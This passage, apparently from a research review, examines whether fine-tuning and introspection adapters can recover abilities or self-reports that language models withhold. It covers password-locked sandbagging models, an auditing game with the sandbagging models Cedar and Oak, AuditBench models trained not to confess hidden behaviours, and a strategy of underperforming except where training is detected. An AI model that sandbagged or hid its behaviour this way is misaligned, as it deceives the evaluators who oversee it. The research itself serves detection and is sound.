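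For a problem $x$, the model learns to give the strong answer $y_{\text{strong}}$ when the password is given, and otherwise to imitate the weak answer $y_{\text{weak}}$, including its mistakes.

Greenblatt and colleagues used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as the password. They put a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, in 80% of the weak examples, presumably so that the model would respond to the right sentence and not to any unusual sentence. The weak model was usually Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, while the strong models had 7 billion. They first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing the model, so it couldn't improve by remembering answers.

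The experiment produces three scores on the same test problems: without the password, with the password, and without the password after fine-tuning. The share of the hidden performance that training recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a locked model solves 20% of problems without the password, 60% with it and 50% after training, then $R$ is 75%. In an ordinary comparison of explanations, $S_{\text{locked}}$ comes from the default explanations and $S_{\text{tuned}}$ from the fine-tuned reference, but nobody has the password needed for the third score, so $R$ is unknown.

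### Explaining why a program is wrong

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and code critique. Only code critique requires an explanation, because the model has to explain the bug that GPT-4 had put into a working program. The researchers got 3,726 reference critiques from GPT-4's records of these bugs.

To score an explanation, they converted it and GPT-4's critique into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. They counted the explanation as valid if the similarity between the two embeddings was at least 0.8. They chose that threshold after labelling 50 critiques by hand, and found the score about as informative as a rating from GPT-4 and much cheaper.

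The strong model for this task first learned to imitate GPT-4's critiques. It then wrote pairs of its own critiques, and training made the one closer to GPT-4's more probable. The model performed better after this second stage than after imitation alone.

When the researchers tried to unlock the model by training it on GPT-4's critiques, a handful of examples improved its score a lot, but the score then levelled off well below what the model reached with the password. Training on critiques written by the strong model brought the score very close to the one with the password. On programming and mathematics, either source of examples was enough.

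Their explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model can't imitate GPT-4's critiques well, and that training with rewards works better than imitation on this task. If they are right, the lock didn't cause the shortfall, because a model with no lock would also have fallen short if it had only imitated GPT-4. That is why the strong model needed its second stage. However, the second stage rewarded the same closeness that the test measures, so some of the strong model's advantage may come from wording its critiques as GPT-4 would, without understanding the bugs any better.

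In a real audit, the evaluator can't get the strong model's critiques without the password. The natural substitute is a better model's explanations, but those fell short here. Suppose that a model's default critiques are valid 15% of the time, that it could reach 60%, and that training on a better model's critiques brings it to 40%. The evaluator would report a gap of 25 points when the true gap is 45. A reference built from explanations that the model can't imitate understates the model's best effort, and collecting more of them won't help.

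Using explanations in the model's own words should help. Hase and Potts do something similar when they have an untrained copy of the model rewrite its faulty reasoning. But if the model is hiding an ability, the copy might hold back too.

### Unlocking with scores alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without any good examples, using only a signal for whether each answer was correct. In expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. They did this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 graded answers. They also ran 12 rounds of the pairwise training described above.

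On programming and code critique, both methods recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the weak answers the locked model imitated were good enough. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model imitating its solutions rarely produced a correct one to reward, and the methods recovered less. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random words, training with rewards had no correct answers to reinforce.

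Even where rewards worked, the task was probably easier than in a real audit, because the weak model had learned from the strong model's answers and sometimes answered correctly. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model with a naturally hidden ability might never give a correct answer, so there would be nothing for rewards to strengthen.

A few mediocre examples can help get training started. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, a somewhat better model, before switching to training with rewards, it often reached a high score in fewer steps. They got the best results by switching earlier than the test scores suggested.

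Finer-grained rewards sped up learning a little. For critiques, the researchers replaced the pass mark with the similarity itself. For programs, they used a rating from GPT-3.5, but the model's programs eventually got worse because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the highest rating to incorrect code.

### How many examples, and how good

On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of what fine-tuning could recover. The exam questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. If so, a reference that gives one-word predictions, such as whether removing a hint would change the answer, will probably need more examples than one that writes full explanations.

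"A single example" means one example shown to the model between 256 and 1,024 times. The researchers chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test score, which slightly inflates the result.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, scored higher than Llama-7B but lower, sometimes much lower, than they did with the password. Llama-7B's errors were probably hard to copy in full, so the locked models still gave some of their own better answers. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this shortfall weakens the evidence from real safety evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

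As a check, they also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which should only teach a model to keep underperforming. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was small compared with that of good examples, and strongest after four times as many repetitions as usual, so it can explain only a little of the main result. But it means that almost any training can loosen a lock.

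One control trains a copy of the model on shuffled explanations. If the copy's explanations improve, the training may have unlocked a hidden ability as well as changed their style. If the training makes the copy report real influences more often than imaginary ones, the copy must have some information that the shuffled examples didn't contain.

**Training on one subject and testing on another.** An evaluator may have good examples for only part of what a model might be hiding. To imitate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 examples from a single domain. Training on one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, recovered full performance on the others. Unlocking also carried over between mathematics and programming, even when each domain had its own password. With exam questions, the results varied by subject. The researchers suggest that the correct answer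 in general is more salient to a model than the correct answer in a subject such as biology, so training tends to restore correct answers across domains. All of these domains were locked, however, and the auditing game shows why this matters.

### One example in the auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators could find hidden abilities without being told which models had them. A red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B: Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises that require software tools. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had not been trained to underperform. A blue team then had to identify which models had been.

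The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without permission to train them, and two with permission. Its main method was to find a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably got right and the model reliably got wrong, fine-tune the model on Claude's answer up to 64 times, and keep the version that scored best on the whole test. The table shows some of the results, including several the researchers obtained after the game.

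| Model | Test | Before | With password | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar | Programming (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| Cedar | Hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Oak | Hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (honest) | Science questions | 55% | – | 65% |
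| Yew (honest) | Science questions | 26% | – | 35% |
| Maple (honest) | Science questions | 49% | – | 54% |
| Baobab (honest) | Tic-tac-toe | 28% | – | 98% |
| Maple (honest) | Tic-tac-toe | 5% | – | 59% |

Training on one example restored at least the full password score wherever Cedar or Oak was underperforming. These results raised the blue team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises and wrongly concluded that it wasn't sandbagging. Oak's 64% therefore comes from the later analysis, when the researchers already knew that it was.

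The training often did more than undo the lock. On science questions Cedar gained 17 points, but the password accounts for only 8. The other 9 are in line with the 5 to 10 points that the honest models gained from the same kind of training. Oak gained 36 points, and the password accounts for 13. Another 16 would bring it back to the original Llama-3.3-70B's score of 57%, which suggests that the red team's training had done damage that the password didn't reverse. One example also raised the original Llama from 57% to 63%, about where Oak ended up. An auditor who saw only Oak's scores before and after training would have thought the lock's effect was almost three times as large as it was.

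So even when a model was deliberately trained to hide an ability, its score with the password isn't a firm upper limit. That score shows how much the lock hides, but further training can add new ability or repair other damage.

Baobab's 10-point gain on science questions was one reason the blue team kept believing, wrongly, that it was sandbagging. Some of that gain may come from selection, because the researchers tested the model at five points during training and kept the best version. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% and they scored it on 100 new questions each time, the best of five scores would average about 56%. Using the same questions each time makes the effect smaller. As with prompts, choosing the version on separate practice cases avoids the problem.

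Tic-tac-toe produced the most misleading results because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Similarly, if the professor's remark is the right explanation in most training and test cases, the copy can score well by always naming it.

In hindsight, a threshold on points gained could have separated the models. Leaving out tic-tac-toe, no honest model gained more than 10 points, while Cedar and Oak gained at least 17 wherever the password was worth 10 points or more. But the blue team had no way of knowing where to set the threshold, and a handful of models is too few to establish one. The right threshold would also depend on the task and on how much the honest model had left to learn.

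Even a reliable rule would detect only that a model underperforms, not whether it does so intentionally. In a commentary on the experiment, Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, point out that password-locking has the same structure as innocent underperformance, because in both cases the model does better under some condition the evaluator hasn't found. A large explanation gap is therefore only weak evidence that a model is deliberately withholding anything.

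**Training on the wrong task.** Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or programming didn't raise its hacking score at all. Cedar had been underperforming on both science and hacking, so training that removed the habit in science also removed it in hacking. Oak's training had no habit to remove, because Oak wasn't underperforming on reasoning or programming. The blue team also trained both models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, which had unlocked some models in earlier research, but neither model improved.

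An evaluator therefore can't assume that training a model to give one kind of explanation honestly will make it honest in another. A model that explains bugs willingly but hides what influences its own answers would resemble Oak. Fine-tuning it on code critiques might not stop it from hiding those influences, and the evaluator would need to include self-explanations in the training examples.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

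Before it could train the models, the blue team relied mainly on prompts. It put worked examples in the prompt and tried sixteen other openings, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Taylor and colleagues found that these prompts largely misled the team. Cedar improved less than the honest model Yew. Unrelated text sometimes raised an honest model's score as much as a serious attempt to bring out an ability. Each model also responded to different prompts, so the team's trusted comparison model was a poor guide. The researchers later compared all the cases and found that prompts had improved scores about equally whether or not the model was underperforming on the task.

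Prompts were informative only when the researchers compared each model with the original the red team had made it from. The locked models then generally gained more than their originals. But an outside auditor will seldom have a version of the same model known to be honest.

This limits what an evaluator can learn from splitting an explanation gap into the part that prompting recovers and the part that needs training. A model may still be hiding a lot, as Cedar was, even if better prompts recover almost nothing. A large recovery may just mean that the original question was bad.

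Fine-tuning also seems to work better than steering against stronger locks. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened their locks with circuit breaking, training that disrupts the internal activity a model would need for the task. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still recover the hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, failed.

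### Are planted locks too easy to undo?

A lock that researchers add late in a model's training may be easier to remove than one present from the start. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. They trained some models with the lock from the start and added it to others afterwards. The first group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent. Fine-tuning still unlocked them with a small number of examples, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task did not resemble explanation.

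Fine-tuning may also bring out a locked model's hidden ability more easily than an ordinary model's unused one. A locked model has been trained on thousands of strong answers to prompts containing the password, while an ordinary model that could explain itself well may never have written such an explanation. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that fine-tuning could need many more examples in the ordinary case, so they consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about innocent failures. This limits how well the results apply to explanations, because a poor explanation seems at least as likely to come from a bad question or a tendency to answer briefly as from concealment.

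Their results may not apply well to deliberate sandbagging either. Taylor and Bloom think Cedar and Oak probably don't think of themselves as underperforming, because the training gave them a reflex to answer like a weaker model but no reason to do so. A model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might resist being trained out of it. For example, Taylor and colleagues describe how it could perform well wherever it recognises signs of training, such as easily checked answers, and keep underperforming elsewhere. A password-locked model has no such strategy. But a model that has to reason about when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. The researchers have released another model, Willow, that is more likely to think of itself as sandbagging, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

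The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study for general readers, cautions that this kind of training may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily demonstrate perfect performance. Most explanations fall between such tasks and the benchmark questions in the game. An evaluator can often check whether an explanation names a real cause, but not whether the explanation is the best the model could have given.

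### From explaining code to explaining oneself

Code critique is the task in these experiments closest to self-explanation, but everything the model needs to explain a bug is in the program it has just read. To explain its own answer, it may need information about its own processing that it can't put into words, or can't use at all. A planted lock also guarantees that the ability is there to recover, whereas Li and colleagues think that models often have to acquire self-explanation through fine-tuning.

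In one study, researchers applied the adapter from *Introspection Adapters* (2026) to the locked models Cedar and Oak and asked them about themselves. The answers described underperformance without a password, but gave the wrong kinds of question and the wrong triggers.

Withheld self-report may also occur naturally. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examines whether models can detect a concept that researchers have planted in their internal activity. Signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones, before the model answered. This might happen because training on human feedback discourages claims of self-awareness, because such claims are rare in training text, or because models default to a cautious "no" when a question is very unfamiliar. The researchers didn't test these explanations. The case resembles a hidden ability, but researchers have no password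 that would reveal how good the model's reports could be.

A brief search found no study that locks a model's self-explanations and measures how well fine-tuning recovers them, but the methods for one already exist. Researchers could train a model to name the hints that sway its answers, as Hase and Potts did, and then train it to name them only when it sees a password and to give a bland reason otherwise. They would need to rerun the questions with and without hints on the locked model, because adding the lock might change which hints influence it. They could then fine-tune it on new kinds of hint, without the password, and measure how much of the hidden performance returns.

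That study would need a second model that had never learned to name hints but gave equally bland reasons. If the same fine-tuning improved both models equally, the examples could have taught the skill from scratch, and the locked model's recovery would be weak evidence that the training had brought out its hidden ability.

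## Training a model to report behaviours it was never given labels for

An evaluator can test a copy on new kinds of hint, but the copy has still learned from its training examples that hints influence its answers. It would be more convincing if a model correctly reported a behaviour that none of its training examples mentioned.

Researchers have tried to get such reports by planting a different behaviour in each of many copies of one model, then training a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. They then attach the adapter to a copy with a behaviour they left out of the training. The resulting report isn't yet a self-explanation, because it describes a general habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, and not the cause of a particular answer.

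### Reporting a hidden topic

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained each of 4,760 copies of a model to talk about a particular topic only after a trigger. One copy of Qwen3-8B talked about basketball if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. The researchers trained an adapter on 4,660 copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. A judging model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 1.21 without the adapter and 4.76 with it, although the question didn't include the trigger.

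The training labels didn't include the 100 test topics, and the copies could hardly have guessed them from among thousands of possible topics. The copies must have drawn on the way planting the topics had changed their weights.

The skill was narrow, however. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter on copies that had learned to write news stories about a single event, and it reported the matching headline well. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored only 1.22 on the topic copies, both little better than using no adapter.

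An adapter trained to report the triggers named none of the 100 correctly for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recognise a code without being able to work backwards from its behaviour to the code. This would be a serious limitation for explanations. If a copy mentions basketball because the message contained a certain code, the explanation needs to name that code.

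### How an introspection adapter is trained

*Introspection Adapters* describes a broader version of the method, tested mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers built 682 copies of the model in eight categories. One copy always recommended the cheapest home, another downplayed fire risks, and another answered certain questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers trained the main adapter on six of the categories.

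Write $M$ for the original model, $\Delta_i$ for the weights that plant behaviour $i$, and $A$ for the adapter. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,x,y}\left[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a general question, such as whether the model behaves unusually on certain prompts, and $y$ is a correct description of the planted behaviour. Training changes only $A$. Learning the format and the most common behaviours can lower the loss to some extent, but to lower it further, $A$ has to make the report depend on $\Delta_i$.

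The researchers also tried to plant the behaviours using data that didn't describe them. For the copies that follow a simple rule, such as choosing the cheapest home, they had another model remove any mention of the rule from the responses while keeping the choices. Otherwise a copy could have reported the rule by repeating a sentence it had learned.

Every copy in the training set has something striking to report, so the adapter may make any model report something striking. The researchers added a second stage to reduce these inventions. They kept 10% of the planted behaviours out of the first stage, had those copies describe themselves with the adapter attached, and had a judge score each description from 1 to 10. They then paired a good description $y^+$, which had to score at least 7, with a description $y^-$ that scored at least 2 points lower. Some pairs set the true description against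 that of an unrelated behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs, in its standard form by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the good description gains probability relative to the bad one.

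DPO increased the rate of correct reports, but the preference pairs never teach the adapter that a model may have nothing to report. The judge's instructions give bland statements like "I try to be helpful" a score of 3 or 4, so they can never be the preferred description.

### New behaviours in familiar categories

The simplest test uses new behaviours from the same categories as the training set. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen3 models of three sizes, using only the supervised stage. The rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so the explanation gap for the largest model is at least 67 points.

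More varied training helped on familiar categories but much less on unfamiliar ones. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories instead of one raised the rate from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours of the same kinds. On AuditBench, a set of models built by other means, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

### Models trained not to confess

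To build AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour by training either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected confessions, had another model remove the admissions, and trained on the result. A second version of this training also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with both planting methods and both versions of the training against confessing gave 56 models.

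An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with each model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. *Introspection Adapters* reports that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that an auditor could do about as well with a method that needs no training.

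The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This is a lenient standard, because an auditor would also see the wrong descriptions and wouldn't know which to believe. The grader also accepts rough matches. For example, its instructions count a promise to mention animal welfare in every discussion as a correct report of withholding information from users who might harm animals.

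Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so a correct report may just repeat the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these models confessed more readily than the others, even after the training against confession. Correct reports from the models that learned from conversations are better evidence that a model can report behaviour that was never described to it.

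AuditBench is still closer to a case of deliberately withheld explanations than most of the available evidence, because many of its models could report their behaviour before they were trained not to. An evaluator could use the confession rate from before that training as a reference, as researchers use a password-locked model's score with the password, and measure how much of that rate the adapter restores.

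### Latent information and the skill of reporting it

To report a behaviour correctly without guessing, a model needs information about the behaviour in its weights or internal activity and the skill to put that information into words. As with the hidden topics, the information must come from the tested model, but the adapter may supply the skill.

An experiment by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, supports the first point. They train a different kind of adapter separately for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They taught a model to switch to French after a trigger and trained a reporting adapter at each of five stages of that training. When the behaviour was absent or weak, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report in any of five attempts. Once the model had largely learned the behaviour, more than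 half did. If the reports had merely repeated the fine-tuning data, they should have appeared from the start.

*Introspection Adapters* suggests that this skill is latent too. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to about 2.4 times the untrained rate. So few parameters are unlikely to hold a new method for reading a model's habits, so most of the mechanism was probably there already. In preliminary results from an online analysis, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, adding a vector that shifts the model towards a particular persona matched the adapter's detection rate, which also suggests that the skill is latent.

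A model may have the mechanisms it needs to report its own behaviours but be unable to use them without help. Finding the small change that let it do so required training on hundreds of copies of the model with known behaviours. Without that change, even the largest Qwen3 model tested rarely gave a correct report.

The researchers also looked inside a copy that adds a safety warning to every sentence. Without an adapter, words about hazards and protective gear were already prominent in its middle layers but faded before the output. With the adapter, they persisted to the end. The words in the middle layers could reflect information about the habit that the model has but doesn't report without the adapter. They could also be the start of the habit itself, since a model about to write a safety warning needs the same words.

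Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured separately whether information is present in a model and whether the model can report it. They disturbed the internal activity of OLMo 3 32B during one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence had been altered. Early in the model's original training, a simple classifier that read the internal activity found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. So the information was easy to find long before the model could report it. The classifier also beat chance, at 37.2%, on a network with random weights, which has no learned skills.

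These disturbances were artificial, and planted habits may not work the same way. Still, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can train small models to locate such disturbances, so training can improve at least this reporting skill.

The distinction matters for interpreting an explanation gap because a model can only withhold a report it is able to make. If the adapter supplied the ability to report, the original model was not sandbagging when it failed to do so, even though it already contained the information.

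### False reports

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. They were promoting a rival method, but their results agree with the original researchers' warning about false reports. With five attempts per question, every question produced at least one correct report for a model that inserts French phrases into its answers, but no question did for a model that answers entirely in French. Across all eight models, 59% of the responses described an invented behaviour, and the share was close to 100% where the adapter failed completely.

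Even the successful results should be read with some caution. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the adapter's default training split and found that it included the data for both behaviours with near-perfect results, although they couldn't confirm that the released adapter used that split. For the French phrases, the adapter went from reporting the behaviour almost perfectly to almost never reporting it when only the way the model had been fine-tuned changed.

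The mix of models in the training set also affects what the adapter reports. When the researchers added harmless role-playing models, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench, where most behaviours are concerning, fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that the many benign examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found that starting the model's reply with misleading or even neutral words could induce a false report nearly every time.

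This makes the result on sandbagging hard to interpret. With an adapter attached, Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models from the auditing game, described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. If one model in five were sandbagging, a single such response would raise the probability that the model was sandbagging from 20% to only about 34%. The adapter had also trained on sandbagging models, so it may have responded to some other feature that Cedar and Oak shared with them. The researchers had no harmless versions of Llama to rule this out.

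Asking about specific behaviours may reduce false reports. The researchers trained one version of the adapter on both yes-or-no and open questions, and it was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a suggested behaviour. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained were also better at judging a suggested cause than at explaining freely.

### Missing causes

Even correct reports may leave out the reason for a behaviour. The researchers applied the adapter to a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the trained model reported 16 of its 52 biased behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour nobody had trained directly. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores, which was what connected all 52.

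The results were similar for nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included the unusual compliance 57.8% of the time. The codes didn't appear in the reports. In one successful case, the first guess was that the model discourages people from seeking emergency care, a false claim that is common in this adapter's reports.

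An evaluator who built a fine-tuned reference this way might therefore get a reasonably good account of what a model tends to do, but a poor account of why.

### Behaviours the model already had

An evaluator will usually want explanations of a model as it is, rather than of something planted in a copy. To test whether an adapter can give them, the researchers started from an AuditBench model that already had a hidden behaviour, planted other behaviours in copies of it, and trained an adapter to report only those. When they attached the adapter to the starting model, it correctly reported the original behaviour in 8% to 10% of responses. When they instead planted the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rate was 22% to 26%. Without an adapter, the rate was 0%.

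The drop makes sense given the loss, because every copy in this experiment had the original behaviour but every label described something else, so training made reports of the original behaviour less probable. It is encouraging that some reports remained, although the test covered only two behaviours. For an ordinary model, the false reports are a bigger obstacle. When the researchers applied an adapter to the model it was trained on, many of the behaviours the model reported came from the training set.

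### Shifts that nobody planted

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and measured how readily each complied with harmful requests in 13 categories. They derived the labels by comparing each model with the one it was made from. Given a category such as fraud, the adapted model had to report whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

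Yoshida and colleagues also designed an adapter that processes the changes fine-tuning makes separately from the original model's activity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for new models. It includes results for a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
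|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest training label | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Model without an adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| New adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Every gain over the untrained models is large, but a program that always gives the same answer also beats them by a wide margin, so most of the gain need not come from knowledge of the tested model. On new categories, the ordinary adapter does worse than this program for both models, and the new adapter clearly beats the program only for Qwen.

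Macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, is a fairer score than accuracy when one label is much more common than the others. On new models and categories, the new adapter scores 43.5 for Qwen, compared with 21.7 for always giving the same answer. For Gemma the scores are 26.3 and 22.5, so there is little sign that the adapter gets any information from the model. The test set was also small, roughly a tenth of the 213 models.

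The adapters' one advantage over the probe is that they can describe a change in words. In free-form reports of how a model's behaviour had shifted, both kinds of adapter scored well above the untrained models, and the new kind did best in every comparison. Their reports, too, were less accurate for categories the training hadn't covered.

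## How training to explain changes the model being explained

Training a model to explain itself can also change its ordinary behaviour. This behavioural drift is a problem when a fine-tuned copy serves as the reference, because the copy may explain its own behaviour accurately in ways that are false of the original model.

Suppose again that the original answers A with a hint and B without it, while the copy answers B either way. Asked what removing the hint would do, the copy outputs that the answer would stay the same, which is correct for the copy. But an evaluator who reads this as a description of the original will wrongly conclude that the hint had no effect. If the original's default explanation also left out the hint, the copy's response will seem to confirm that explanation.

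For this reason, Li and colleagues treat the original model as fixed and score the explainer, which is a copy of it, against the original's recorded behaviour. This determines which explanation counts as correct, but it doesn't ensure that the explainer will give it.

### Explanations that follow the copy

Guo and colleagues tested which of the two models a copy's explanations describe. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on three tasks, each with its own kind of cue:

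- MMLU questions, with a hint as the cue.
- Personal disputes from Reddit, where the model judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The cue was an instruction that presented the story as someone else's post.
- Harmless and harmful requests, which the model could answer or refuse. The cue was a description of the user, such as a certified sex-education teacher.

Each label, such as "The response would change to B", came from running the original model on a case with and without the cue and applying a fixed rule to the two results. The labels stayed the same throughout training, even as the copy's behaviour changed.

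The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_{\text{copy}}(e\mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}}(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first part is the ordinary supervised loss on the label $e$ for the question $q$. The second uses KL divergence to keep the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's. KL divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. If the original gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the copy gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The weight $\lambda$ on the second part was 1 in the main experiment and 0 in a comparison that left that part out.

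The researchers then reran the trained copy with and without each cue and worked out the correct explanations of its new behaviour. This let them score the same explanations twice, once against the copy's new behaviour and once against the original model's.

With the second part of the loss, the explanations fitted the copy better than the original on all three tasks, even though every label came from the original. On the hint questions, they matched the copy's behaviour 88% of the time and the original's 78.5%. Where the correct explanations for the two models differed, the copy's explanations matched its own behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the second part, the copy's behaviour drifted much further from the original's, and its explanations fitted the original better than the copy.

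The copy's behaviour might simply have become easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh Qwen3-8B on the copy's answers and explanations. It matched the copy's correct explanations 78.5% of the time, well below the copy's 88%. The copy also did well both on cases with a change and on cases without one, so it wasn't always predicting the same outcome. The coupling also appeared in four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B.

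The copy may be answering the question again without the hint, as Qwen may have done in Li and colleagues' experiment. That would also help explain why refusals, which depend on a long reply, gave the weakest result. If so, the coupling shows that the copy can predict itself, but not that it has any record of what swayed an earlier answer.

### Shared processing

Guo and colleagues also looked for the coupling inside the network. They paired questions that had the same hint but different outcomes, so that removing the hint would change the answer to one question and not to the other. Using activation patching, they copied internal activity from one question into the other, one layer and word at a time. They did this while the model was answering and again while it was explaining. They measured the effect as

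$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for an output before it becomes a probability. The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the output for the source question.

If answering and explaining rely on the same internal activity, a patch that shifts one should shift the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the copy whose behaviour the researchers had kept close to the original, 0.527 in the copy trained without that constraint, and 0.20 in the untrained model. Training seems to have connected the explanations to processing that already produced the answers, and more strongly in the first copy, which describes itself.

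The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, which the explanation also has to state. When the researchers repeated the test with that answer, the effects were smaller and were related in only one of the two patching directions. This version of the test is noisier because the two prompts no longer share the patched words, but the researchers can't explain why the direction matters.

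Training a model to talk about a behaviour can evidently also produce the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński ran into this related problem with the reporting adapters they train for individual models. Their training pushes a model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with a hidden behaviour while the model describes itself. On its own, this can make a model that has learned to switch to French reply in French instead of reporting the habit, so they had to add a loss term that keeps the output in coherent English.

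### When the explanations follow the copy

Guo and colleagues proposed that explanations follow the copy when the labels stay close enough to what the copy currently does. Several of their experiments support this. When they varied $\lambda$, this coupling appeared at values of about 0.005 and above, roughly where the copy's behaviour also became much closer to the original's.

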